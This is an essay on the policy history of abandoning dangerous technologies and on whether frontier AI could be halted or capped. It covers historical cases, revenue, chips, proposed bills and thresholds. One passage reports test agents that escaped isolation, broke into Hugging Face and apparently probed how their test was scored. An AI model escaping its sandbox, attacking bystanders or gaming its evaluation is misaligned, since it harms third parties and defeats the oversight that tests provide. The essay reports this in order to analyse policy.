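The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, uses a stricter test. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm that would not fall directly on them. Their reason might be a risk to other people, an ethical objection, or even a danger they did not believe in themselves.

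This rules out most of the seven cases. The sponsors of the nuclear bomber and Clinch River gave up little of value. The Shuttle's dangers fell on NASA's own crews. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists airships and biological weapons, but only as plausible candidates that the group has not investigated. Nuclear power is the only investigated case that is also among the seven here.

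Even nuclear power passes the test less clearly than its total cost suggests. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* lists uncertainty over who could have captured the lost value as the biggest doubt about its own cases. In Germany, for example, Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the phase-out cost roughly $12 billion a year, but most of that was the cost of carbon dioxide and deaths from air pollution. No power company or finance minister would have received that money if the reactors had stayed open. The extra operating costs that AI Impacts takes from the same study were $1.6 billion a year, about an eighth of the total.

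The full cost therefore greatly overstates how tempted German politicians were to continue. The harm they wanted to avoid was also partly their own, because people who feared an accident could vote them out. A government may be less willing to protect bystanders who live abroad or have not been born yet.

In the United States the value forgone depends heavily on what one compares nuclear power with. AI Impacts assumes that under different rules, reactors could produce electricity for $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year. If reactors replaced coal for a fifth of that, the direct saving would be

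4 billion × 0.2 × $20 = $16 billion a year.

But AI Impacts finds hardly any direct saving if the reactors replaced natural gas, which by 2022 supplied twice as much American electricity as coal. The benefits would then be mostly cleaner air and lower carbon emissions, which again a reactor's owner could not easily charge for.

### How far economics explains the cases

Some critics would say there is little need to talk of restraint, since governments drop technologies that do not pay. A paper on new reactor designs from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes past US hopes for nuclear power as "repeatedly crushed under the weight of construction delays and cost overruns". The paper also mentions safety, waste and environmental damage, so it does not treat cost as the only problem.

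Poor value or lack of use was at least part of the reason six of the seven programmes ended. This economic explanation fits the breeders, the bomber and NERVA very well, and the airships reasonably well. It explains why Congress was open to arguments against the supersonic airliner, but not why it accepted them in 1970 rather than in 1967. It fails for the German reactors, which were cheap to run once built.

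Cost and hazard are also not always separate reasons. By AI Impacts' figures, American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts blames stricter safety rules, so on its account a reactor can be uneconomic partly because people once thought it dangerous. It argues that limits on building also kept the industry from learning cheaper methods, which manufacturers usually find as they make more of something.

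That explanation is plausible for nuclear power, although weak demand for electricity had already stopped most orders before Three Mile Island. It does not explain the other cases, because safety rules did not cause the low price of uranium or the speed of ballistic missiles.

### What seven endings leave out

All seven programmes ended, so they cannot be used to estimate how often sponsors abandon a programme. Some programmes with the same hazards survived. For example, Britain and France flew Concorde for 27 years, and France still relies on nuclear power.

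The cases are also too few to show which conditions matter most. Even with only yes-or-no answers, the six questions allow 64 combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. Low military value and an available substitute nearly always occurred together, so it is hard to tell which made stopping easier. The cases are not independent either, since the US government was a sponsor in six of the seven, and the Atomic Energy Commission worked on both the breeder and the nuclear bomber.

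The most serious gap is that none of the seven technologies had high military value when its sponsor gave it up. Nuclear weapons are the obvious place to look for a sponsor that did give up something of that kind. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme. In the version published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Bleek has 17 countries launching programmes and ten acquiring weapons that they could deliver. (A reprint of the summary gives 16 programmes.)

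These numbers look encouraging at first, since two-thirds of the countries that considered the bomb never got it. But the proportion depends on how far a country had gone:

- Of the 31 that explored a programme, 14 did not launch one (45%).
- Of the 17 that launched one, seven did not acquire weapons (41%).
- Of the ten that acquired weapons, one gave them up (10%).

Restraint would look common in a sample of countries that had only considered nuclear weapons, but very rare if the sample were limited to countries that had built them.

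Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, asks why so many countries that started developing nuclear weapons never acquired them. Some did not stop freely. War and inspections ended Iraq's programme after 1991, and American pressure helped to end those of South Korea and Taiwan, which both had American protection as a partial substitute for their own weapons. Other countries may have given up less than they appear to have, because a state can "hedge" by keeping the means to build a weapon fairly quickly without building one.

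The countries with finished weapons have nearly all kept them. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states continued to modernise their arsenals in 2025, and estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Nuclear weapons threaten far more bystanders than anything in the table, but that has not persuaded these governments to disarm.

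### Why South Africa dismantled its bombs

*The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2001) describes South Africa as the only state to have dismantled a nuclear arsenal it had built itself. The country had completed six bombs by 1989, the year F. W. de Klerk became president, and had dismantled them all by mid-1991.

The bombs were meant only to get the United States or another power to step in if the country's territory came under threat, for example from Soviet-backed Cuban troops in Angola. Until then, the government planned to stay silent about them. If a threat arose, it would tell one of those powers about them in secret. If that failed, it might announce the weapons or test one underground. Stumpf (1995), a nuclear official who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, says the plan never got past the silent stage.

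By 1989 the threat was disappearing. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), De Klerk pointed to a ceasefire in Angola, an agreement for 50,000 Cuban troops to leave, the planned independence of neighbouring Namibia and the end of the Cold War. He thought the bombs had become superfluous and were also "an obstacle to the development of South Africa's international relations".

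South Africa also now stood to gain from disarming. Other countries had cut it off from nuclear fuel and technology, and joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would bar it from having nuclear weapons, could restore that trade. Stumpf says the government had not seriously considered joining earlier because it expected no benefit while apartheid continued. Once de Klerk planned to reform the political system, giving up the bombs could help end the country's isolation.

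Cost did not end the programme. *White Elephants* (Babbage 2004) cites official estimates of 750 million rand for the whole programme, less than 0.5% of the defence budget, and about 70 million rand a year. The African National Congress, the main black liberation movement, suspected the true figure was much higher. Only about 400 people worked on the programme at any one time, and it was secret, so there were no towns or voters to defend it.

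Babbage does not think the end of the threat fully explains the decision. Keeping a few secret bombs would have cost little and would not have endangered the country. She argues that de Klerk's government feared an ANC government might use the bombs or pass the technology to its allies. By destroying the bombs and joining the treaty, the outgoing government could limit what its successor could do.

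De Klerk denied this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*. He would have had good reason to deny it in 1993, while he was negotiating with the ANC. South Africa destroyed the design information, which fits Babbage's account, because a government worried only about its foreign relations could have kept the papers. But South Africa kept the bombs' enriched uranium, though under international inspection.

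Other historians put less weight on the fear of an ANC bomb. Van Wyk and Möser (2019) credit domestic and regional events, with some influence from the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. *Disarming Apartheid*, a history of the programme's end, describes a government facing sanctions, unrest and pressure from the right. These explanations are compatible. The loss of the threat made disarmament possible, and the prospect of trade and recognition made it attractive. Fear of the next government would help to explain why de Klerk went so far and finished before the transition, but the evidence for it is mostly circumstantial.

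De Klerk also felt he had to answer the sunk-cost argument. He told parliament that the investment had not been wasted, because the enrichment technology was valuable and the uranium could be used to make medical isotopes.

South Africa thus disarmed when its bombs no longer had much value to it. Nixon had similarly given up biological weapons when he still had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and de Klerk had conventional forces far stronger than those of his neighbours. If fear of the ANC played a part, then so did hazard, because the fear was of the ANC controlling the bombs.

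Babbage contrasts South Africa with Ukraine, which surrendered its Soviet warheads reluctantly and under severe pressure from the United States and Russia. Ukraine had inherited those weapons without paying to develop them, so it is not a second case of a government destroying bombs it had sponsored.

### Money, control and rivals

Maas expects restraint to be easier when a technology earns nothing along the way, and the cases support this. Nuclear power was the only one of the seven technologies that paid its own way. Germany's reactors earned money, and closing them took 23 years from the agreement with their owners and required €2.4 billion in compensation.

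Firm control by a single institution, which he also counts as a help, makes it easier to stop a programme when the leader wants to and harder when only outsiders do. Nixon could give up biological weapons almost alone, but Soviet leaders could expand theirs in secret. France announced its large expansion of nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis without a debate in parliament, as AI Impacts notes, and protesters there achieved much less than in Germany, where opponents could work through state governments, courts and coalition partners.

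A legislature's power to refuse money is a similarly unreliable way to stop a programme. Congress ended the supersonic airliner and Clinch River, but it had also kept Clinch River going against Carter's wishes, and it later saved much of the Shuttle's hardware. It refused money when a project needed large new sums, as with the airliner, for which the request had just tripled. A power station funded by its customers' bills does not need an annual vote, so opponents have to pass a law to close it.

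AI Impacts suggests another condition, that someone other than the promoter should judge safety. Regulators are blamed if they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well, so they have reason to be cautious. Kalkar and Monju fit this condition, since in both cases an authority that had not promoted the reactor obstructed it. The Federal Aviation Administration, which was responsible for both promoting the supersonic airliner and judging its safety, never tried to stop it.

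In most of the cases, the sponsors stopped even though their rivals carried on. This only partly counts against the fourth step of the pessimistic argument, because no sponsor believed that stopping would give its rival a decisive advantage. Nuclear-armed states believe that giving up their weapons would do so, and they have kept them.

### Why some decisions lasted

Technologies often come back after one government gives them up. *Are technologies inevitable*, an essay on the Progress Forum, argues that policy can greatly affect when a technology arrives and in what form, but that the major ones tend to appear eventually. Russia's and India's breeder reactors and the renewed American interest in nuclear propulsion fit this view. Seven cases from one century can't show whether it is right, and delaying a dangerous technology by several decades may be very valuable in itself.

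Most decisions to abandon a technology lasted as long as the substitute remained adequate. Subsonic jets became cheaper, missiles became more accurate and aeroplanes crossed oceans with hundreds of passengers, so the United States had no reason to bring back the supersonic airliner, the nuclear-powered bomber or the naval airship. When Russia lost confidence that its ballistic missiles could get through American defences, it turned to a nuclear-powered missile. When gas became expensive in 2022, Belgium decided to keep two reactors. Germany also lost its cheap gas, but by then the owners of its last reactors were too far along with closing them.

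## Whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

Most of the seven abandoned programmes had little military value left when they ended, and most had an adequate substitute. Frontier AI is in a much stronger position in late 2026. American and Chinese officials value it highly, customers pay for it, and companies finance most of the work themselves, so Congress can't end it by withholding funds as it did with the supersonic airliner. Two conditions are more favourable to stopping, since many voters want AI to slow down and the most capable systems depend on a handful of companies.

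The United States still sponsors frontier AI, although it pays for little of it. The White House promotes AI as a national goal, the Pentagon buys it, and federal officials try to stop states from restricting it.

### Military value

President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). The Pentagon had already signed contracts in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI.)

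The hazard is also harder to separate from the military value than it was with earlier technologies. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own safety rules. A model that can find unknown flaws in software and use them to break into a network is dangerous to hospitals and banks, and an intelligence agency would want it for the same reason. Airship designers could replace hydrogen with helium and keep most of the lift, but removing a model's ability to attack computers would also remove its value for cyberattacks.

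Officials may be overestimating how much the next models will improve on current ones. The American government has been disappointed by AI before. In the early 1990s its defence research agency, DARPA, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. This is one of Maas's cases in Verfassungsblog. But today's AI works far better than anything DARPA had then, so the government is unlikely to drop it for the same reason.

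Theft is a better military reason for slowing down. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants stricter AI laws, thinks it "entirely possible" that China is stealing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of American models. If so, Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, China has fuller access to these models than the US government does. Each American advance would then strengthen the rival it was supposed to outpace. Some of Nixon's advisers similarly worried that American work on biological weapons would encourage weaker countries to acquire them as a cheap weapon. But Wiblin concludes that companies should fix their security before they train more powerful models, which is a reason to pause the technology, not to abandon it.

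### Whether weaker or narrower systems would do

A government could stop companies from developing more capable AI without taking away the AI that people already use. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would kill everyone, propose such a ban in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. Under their proposal, people could keep ChatGPT and self-driving cars, and medical AI could continue to improve under supervision as long as it did not become too general. Most people would notice only that their chatbot "wouldn't change quite so often".

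Under this plan, existing AI systems would substitute for future ones. The public would lose improvements it had hoped for, as it did with the supersonic airliner, but would keep the service it already relied on, unlike Germans when their reactors closed.

The lost improvements could be valuable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He is not arguing for speed, since the essay asks the industry to slow down, but he runs a company that sells AI, and nobody has shown that such rapid progress is possible. Still, if he is even partly right, people would die during a long halt whom AI could have saved, unless narrow medical systems could make most of the same advances. It is uncertain whether they could, because the models that now propose solutions to old mathematical problems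 are general ones that also find security flaws.

For military purposes, a weaker AI system is a poor substitute for a stronger one unless rivals accept the same limit. This is the biggest difference from the earlier cases, in which the substitute mostly kept its value whatever the rival did. American nuclear missiles, for example, could destroy Soviet cities however much anthrax the Soviet Union made. Computer defences have to keep up with attackers, so a model that protects a network well this year may fail next year against an attacker using a better one.

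### Revenue and investment

AI companies already have large revenues. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. Both figures are unaudited and are scaled up from recent sales to a full year. They don't measure profit.

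Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest share offering in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The offering valued the company at $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026). A ban would now also hurt every shareholder, so the company has many more potential defenders than the makers of biological weapons ever had.

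Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count published by Tom's Hardware. Some of this is for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but much of it is for chips and data centres. The total is more than twice what the United States spent on the Space Shuttle over four decades, adjusted for inflation.

A halt would waste less of this money than the total suggests. Unlike the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, which had only one use, a data centre can go on running existing models or do other computing. The larger loss would be the profits that investors expect from better models. Investors did not seem alarmed by a small delay. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on 30 November, the day Amodei said that the company had postponed its next model, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But the shares were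 recovering from a fall the week before, and investors might react differently to a ban than to a six-week delay.

### What a prohibition would need

In March 1971, 51 senators stopped the supersonic airliner by declining to pay for it. A similar vote would barely affect frontier AI. The Pentagon's four contracts add up to at most $800 million, about a tenth of 1% of what the four big companies planned to spend in 2026. Congress would have to forbid the work, and for that it would need:

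1. a legal definition of the forbidden systems
2. an agency that can inspect companies and refuse permission to train a model
3. a way to discover large training runs that nobody has declared
4. penalties that outweigh the possible profits
5. some hold over foreign developers, through a treaty or control of the chips.

Two companion bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar attempt much of this. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, describes a pause on systems trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations until a federal review process is working. The plan also includes a new cabinet department, a permanent ban on superintelligence and prison sentences of up to 20 years. Both bills are still in committee.

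The midterm elections of November 2026 improved the chances of some AI law, but probably not of this one. Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. A bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks this would be very hard at today's level of concern. The television commentator Bill O'Reilly said he would be surprised if Trump vetoed an AI law, but IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) points out that this is only his expectation.

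Supporters of AI restrictions can also attach smaller measures to bills that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, which a president can veto less easily than a separate AI bill. The airliner's opponents, by contrast, gained from a separate vote in 1971.

States can also block a technology, as a German state did when it stopped the Kalkar breeder reactor by refusing permits. The White House has tried to prevent anything similar with AI. In February 2026 it told a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Trump had already ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's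 *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). California has still proposed rules that include emergency shutdowns, and it matters more than Utah because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

### Chips as a point of control

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, manages roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. With 10,000 of them, reaching the threshold in the Sanders bill would take

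10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 10,000) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A single chip would need about 800 years to do the training, and few companies can supply the number of chips required. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. AI Impacts argues that regulation could work because only a few companies would have to cooperate. The same is true of the laboratories, since only a few train the most capable models.

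The American record on controlling chips is mixed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to the internet company Tencent. If Tencent's chips matched the H100 and worked together efficiently, they could perform 10^25 operations in about two days. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending its H200 chips to China. The department also spent months investigating a Singapore-based data centre company for suspected smuggling before restricting the company's access to American technology in November.

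The concentration that helps a regulator also gives a few companies great political influence.

Congress may soon tighten these controls. OpenAI and Anthropic support three bills that would require closer tracking of chips sold abroad, restrict China's purchases of chipmaking equipment and ban sales of more advanced chips to China for 18 months. The bills are meant to keep the United States ahead, so passing them would not be a step towards abandonment. But a halt would be much easier to enforce later if the government knew where the chips were.

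### Incidents and how people responded

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could attack computers. The agents got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that investigated, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. Nobody was hurt, but it was no longer pure speculation that AI systems might act together against a bystander without being told to.

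Companies responded by pausing some of their work. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that, after further incidents, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The commentator Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released new models by mid-November. Anthropic then delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model from November to January, and said it might wait longer. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and smaller research projects continued. Both were pauses, like the Shuttle's after Challenger, because the companies kept their staff and intended to resume.

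Governments did less. On 29 September Trump and technology executives agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits. At a summit in China in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but also said that the technology had some bad elements and "we have to watch it". The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US Treasury Secretary said that Trump and Xi Jinping later agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement.

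The European Union has stronger legal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can order a company to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. Such an order could deny the largest American laboratories European customers, but it would not directly stop their research, because they train their models elsewhere.

Government and industry have switched positions since the earlier American cases. Manufacturers protested when Kennedy cancelled the nuclear bomber, and they advertised to save the supersonic airliner. Amodei wants the government to have the power to halt development temporarily, but the government does not want that power. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) writes that Trump and his allies dismiss such warnings as exaggerated or self-serving. The companies may benefit from rules that slow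 everyone equally, but by asking for limits they make it easier for a future government to impose them.

Garekar thinks major AI laws are unlikely before a major incident. Liao expects errors in military AI to cost lives repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". The history of nuclear power suggests that even a serious accident has little effect unless opponents are already organised and can force a decision. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the worse possibility that AI may give no useful warning before a disaster that nobody survives. No government could then respond as Merkel did when she closed German reactors after the accident at Fukushima.

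### The argument that AI can be stopped

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the pessimists by listing technologies that governments already restrict, from uranium enrichment to new medicines. They add that every American state requires hairdressers to pass an exam. They think governments could stop AI but have not done so because people do not understand the danger.

Their examples prove less than they suggest. Licensing hairdressers regulates the trade without ending it, and most of the rules they list apply to private businesses in which no government had promised to lead the world. Their argument about understanding is stronger. If superintelligence would kill everyone, nobody could use it to win a war or make a profit. An official who believed this would see no military value in building it, which would remove the main difference between it and the seven abandoned technologies.

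Even so, that official would have a better reason to seek an agreement than to stop alone. Germany removed the danger its reactors posed by closing them, whatever France did. If the United States stopped and China went on to build a superintelligence, Americans would still be in danger. Stopping alone might help somewhat, because rivals would have less to copy or steal, but it would not remove the danger, so persuading a single country is less effective than it was with nuclear power.

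The AI Impacts essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that AI could stop without a global police state. One reason it gives is that most invention in an industry happens in a few cities. Such clusters are hard to build, so if regulation destroys one, the work often ends instead of moving abroad. For example, after American nuclear construction slowed, other countries kept building plants but used designs from before 1970. The essay also argues that preventing an invention is easier than preventing people from copying it, which is a reason to act early.

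It accepts that AI differs from other technologies in three ways, and replies to each:

- Researchers can work remotely, but governments can prosecute them according to where they live as well as where they work.
- People can copy finished software easily, but training a powerful system requires hardware that is easy to track.
- Powerful AI might bring enormous economic gains, but officials can't tell such promises from the hype around other technologies.

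The third reply is less convincing now than when the essay appeared in 2023, because AI companies have large revenues, even if the promises about superintelligence remain unproven. The argument about clusters is also weaker than it was for nuclear power, because China has its own clusters, and rules that drove researchers out of San Francisco would not close a laboratory in Hangzhou.

The essay claims only that some halts have lasted about 50 years, not that any have been permanent. To last longer, it says, an institution has to convince each new generation that it is worth keeping. Governments reversed several nuclear phase-outs decades after Chernobyl, which fits this claim.

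Amodei disagrees with both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful companies can make AI safe. Zvi also says that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself.

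Amodei's point about authoritarian states is serious, but his support for export controls weakens it as an argument against pausing. If the controls can hold China back, the United States can safely pause for longer than he suggests. Otherwise, merely slowing down carries much the same risk as pausing, though to a lesser degree.

### Maas's doubts

In 2022 Maas named three features that had made it easier for a single country to hold back, and thought they were "absent or less strong for AI". The first was a long, uncertain development path with nothing profitable along the way. AI already fit that description poorly, and it fits even less well given the revenue and investment of 2026.

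The second condition was control by a single institution. Several companies in at least two countries now develop frontier AI, so no president can end it as Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons program. A few chip suppliers partly substitute for such an institution, because they could stop most new training for a while. But they don't want to, so a government would have to compel them.

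The third condition was public aversion, which has changed a great deal in the case of AI. An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in September 2026 found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it. Wiblin cites a survey in which only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. Almost 80% of Republicans wanted the government to keep safety rules even if these slowed development. Opinion on AI is therefore much less divided by party than the President's position suggests.

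But people who dislike the fast pace of AI do not necessarily support a ban. Landes reports that about 33 of some 45 local ballot measures on data centres ended in new restrictions, but voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. The case of the supersonic airliner suggests that such complaints can still matter. Many people who objected to the sonic boom had no opinion about the ozone layer, yet they helped build the opposition that finally persuaded Congress. Local objections to data centres could help build opposition to AI in the same way, especially if they make new data centres slower and more expensive to build.

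Maas also thought AI lacked many of the features that had helped countries agree to ban weapons. The technology moves fast and has many civilian uses, which makes a treaty hard to write and verify. He suggested influencing where companies invest in hardware, since early choices can commit an industry to one path for decades. With $725 billion of spending planned for a single year, companies have already made much of that commitment.

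### Giving up one kind of AI

Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones. A government could similarly give up the most dangerous AI and keep the rest. The November proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic would both restrict systems beyond certain thresholds without stopping AI development, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes.

The simplest boundary is the amount of computing used in training. The Sanders bill sets it at 10^25 operations, while the Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, set it at 10^26. A company can work out in advance whether it will cross such a line. But computing is only a rough guide to danger, and it gets worse as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a system that now takes 10^26 operations would take 10^25 in a little over three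 years, and a fixed limit would allow systems it had previously forbidden.

Amodei would rather regulate capability than computing power. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants regulators to block training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Capability is closer to what people fear, but he gives no values for the thresholds. Nobody can fully test a model before building it, whereas Nixon's officials could tell which germ a factory would grow before it started.

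OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. For a text of n words,

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten scores 10, and one that gives a probability of one in five scores 5, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The company has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

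The writer Mike Brock thinks the whole idea is mistaken. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), he notes that experts have offered some 70 definitions of intelligence, and argues that nobody has shown that it comes in amounts. That is a fair criticism of calling perplexity a model's "IQ", but it matters less for the law, which often relies on imperfect measures. Regulators limited aircraft noise, for example, with a scale that only approximated how annoying people found it. A limit on AI has to track danger reasonably well and be hard to cheat, even if it doesn't measure intelligence.

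Another possible boundary is AI that builds its own successor. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. This exception resembles the one Nixon made for defensive research, which outsiders had trouble telling apart from weapons work. It may be just as hard to tell whether a model is making its successor safer or more capable, since the same experiment can do both.

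The agreement between Trump and Xi suggests a boundary based on how AI is used, with machines advising and people making the military decisions. Liao warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may simply accept the machine's recommendations. People would then formally approve each decision while exercising little judgement.

Nixon also faced a boundary problem with toxins, and he solved it by giving them up too. A government could do the same with AI by setting the limit low enough to leave no doubt. Giving up toxins was easy because the United States had small stocks and hardly needed them. With AI, the doubtful cases include the models that companies make their money from and that armed forces want most. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took more than 10^25 operations, so a limit at that level would cover much of what companies now sell.

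Confirming that a country had given up the forbidden models would also be harder. The Army could destroy its germs in public, and the small collection that the CIA secretly kept would decay. A trained model is a file that does not decay, and a hidden copy works as well as the original. But running a large model for many users takes many chips, so inspectors would probably do better to monitor data centres than to search for files.
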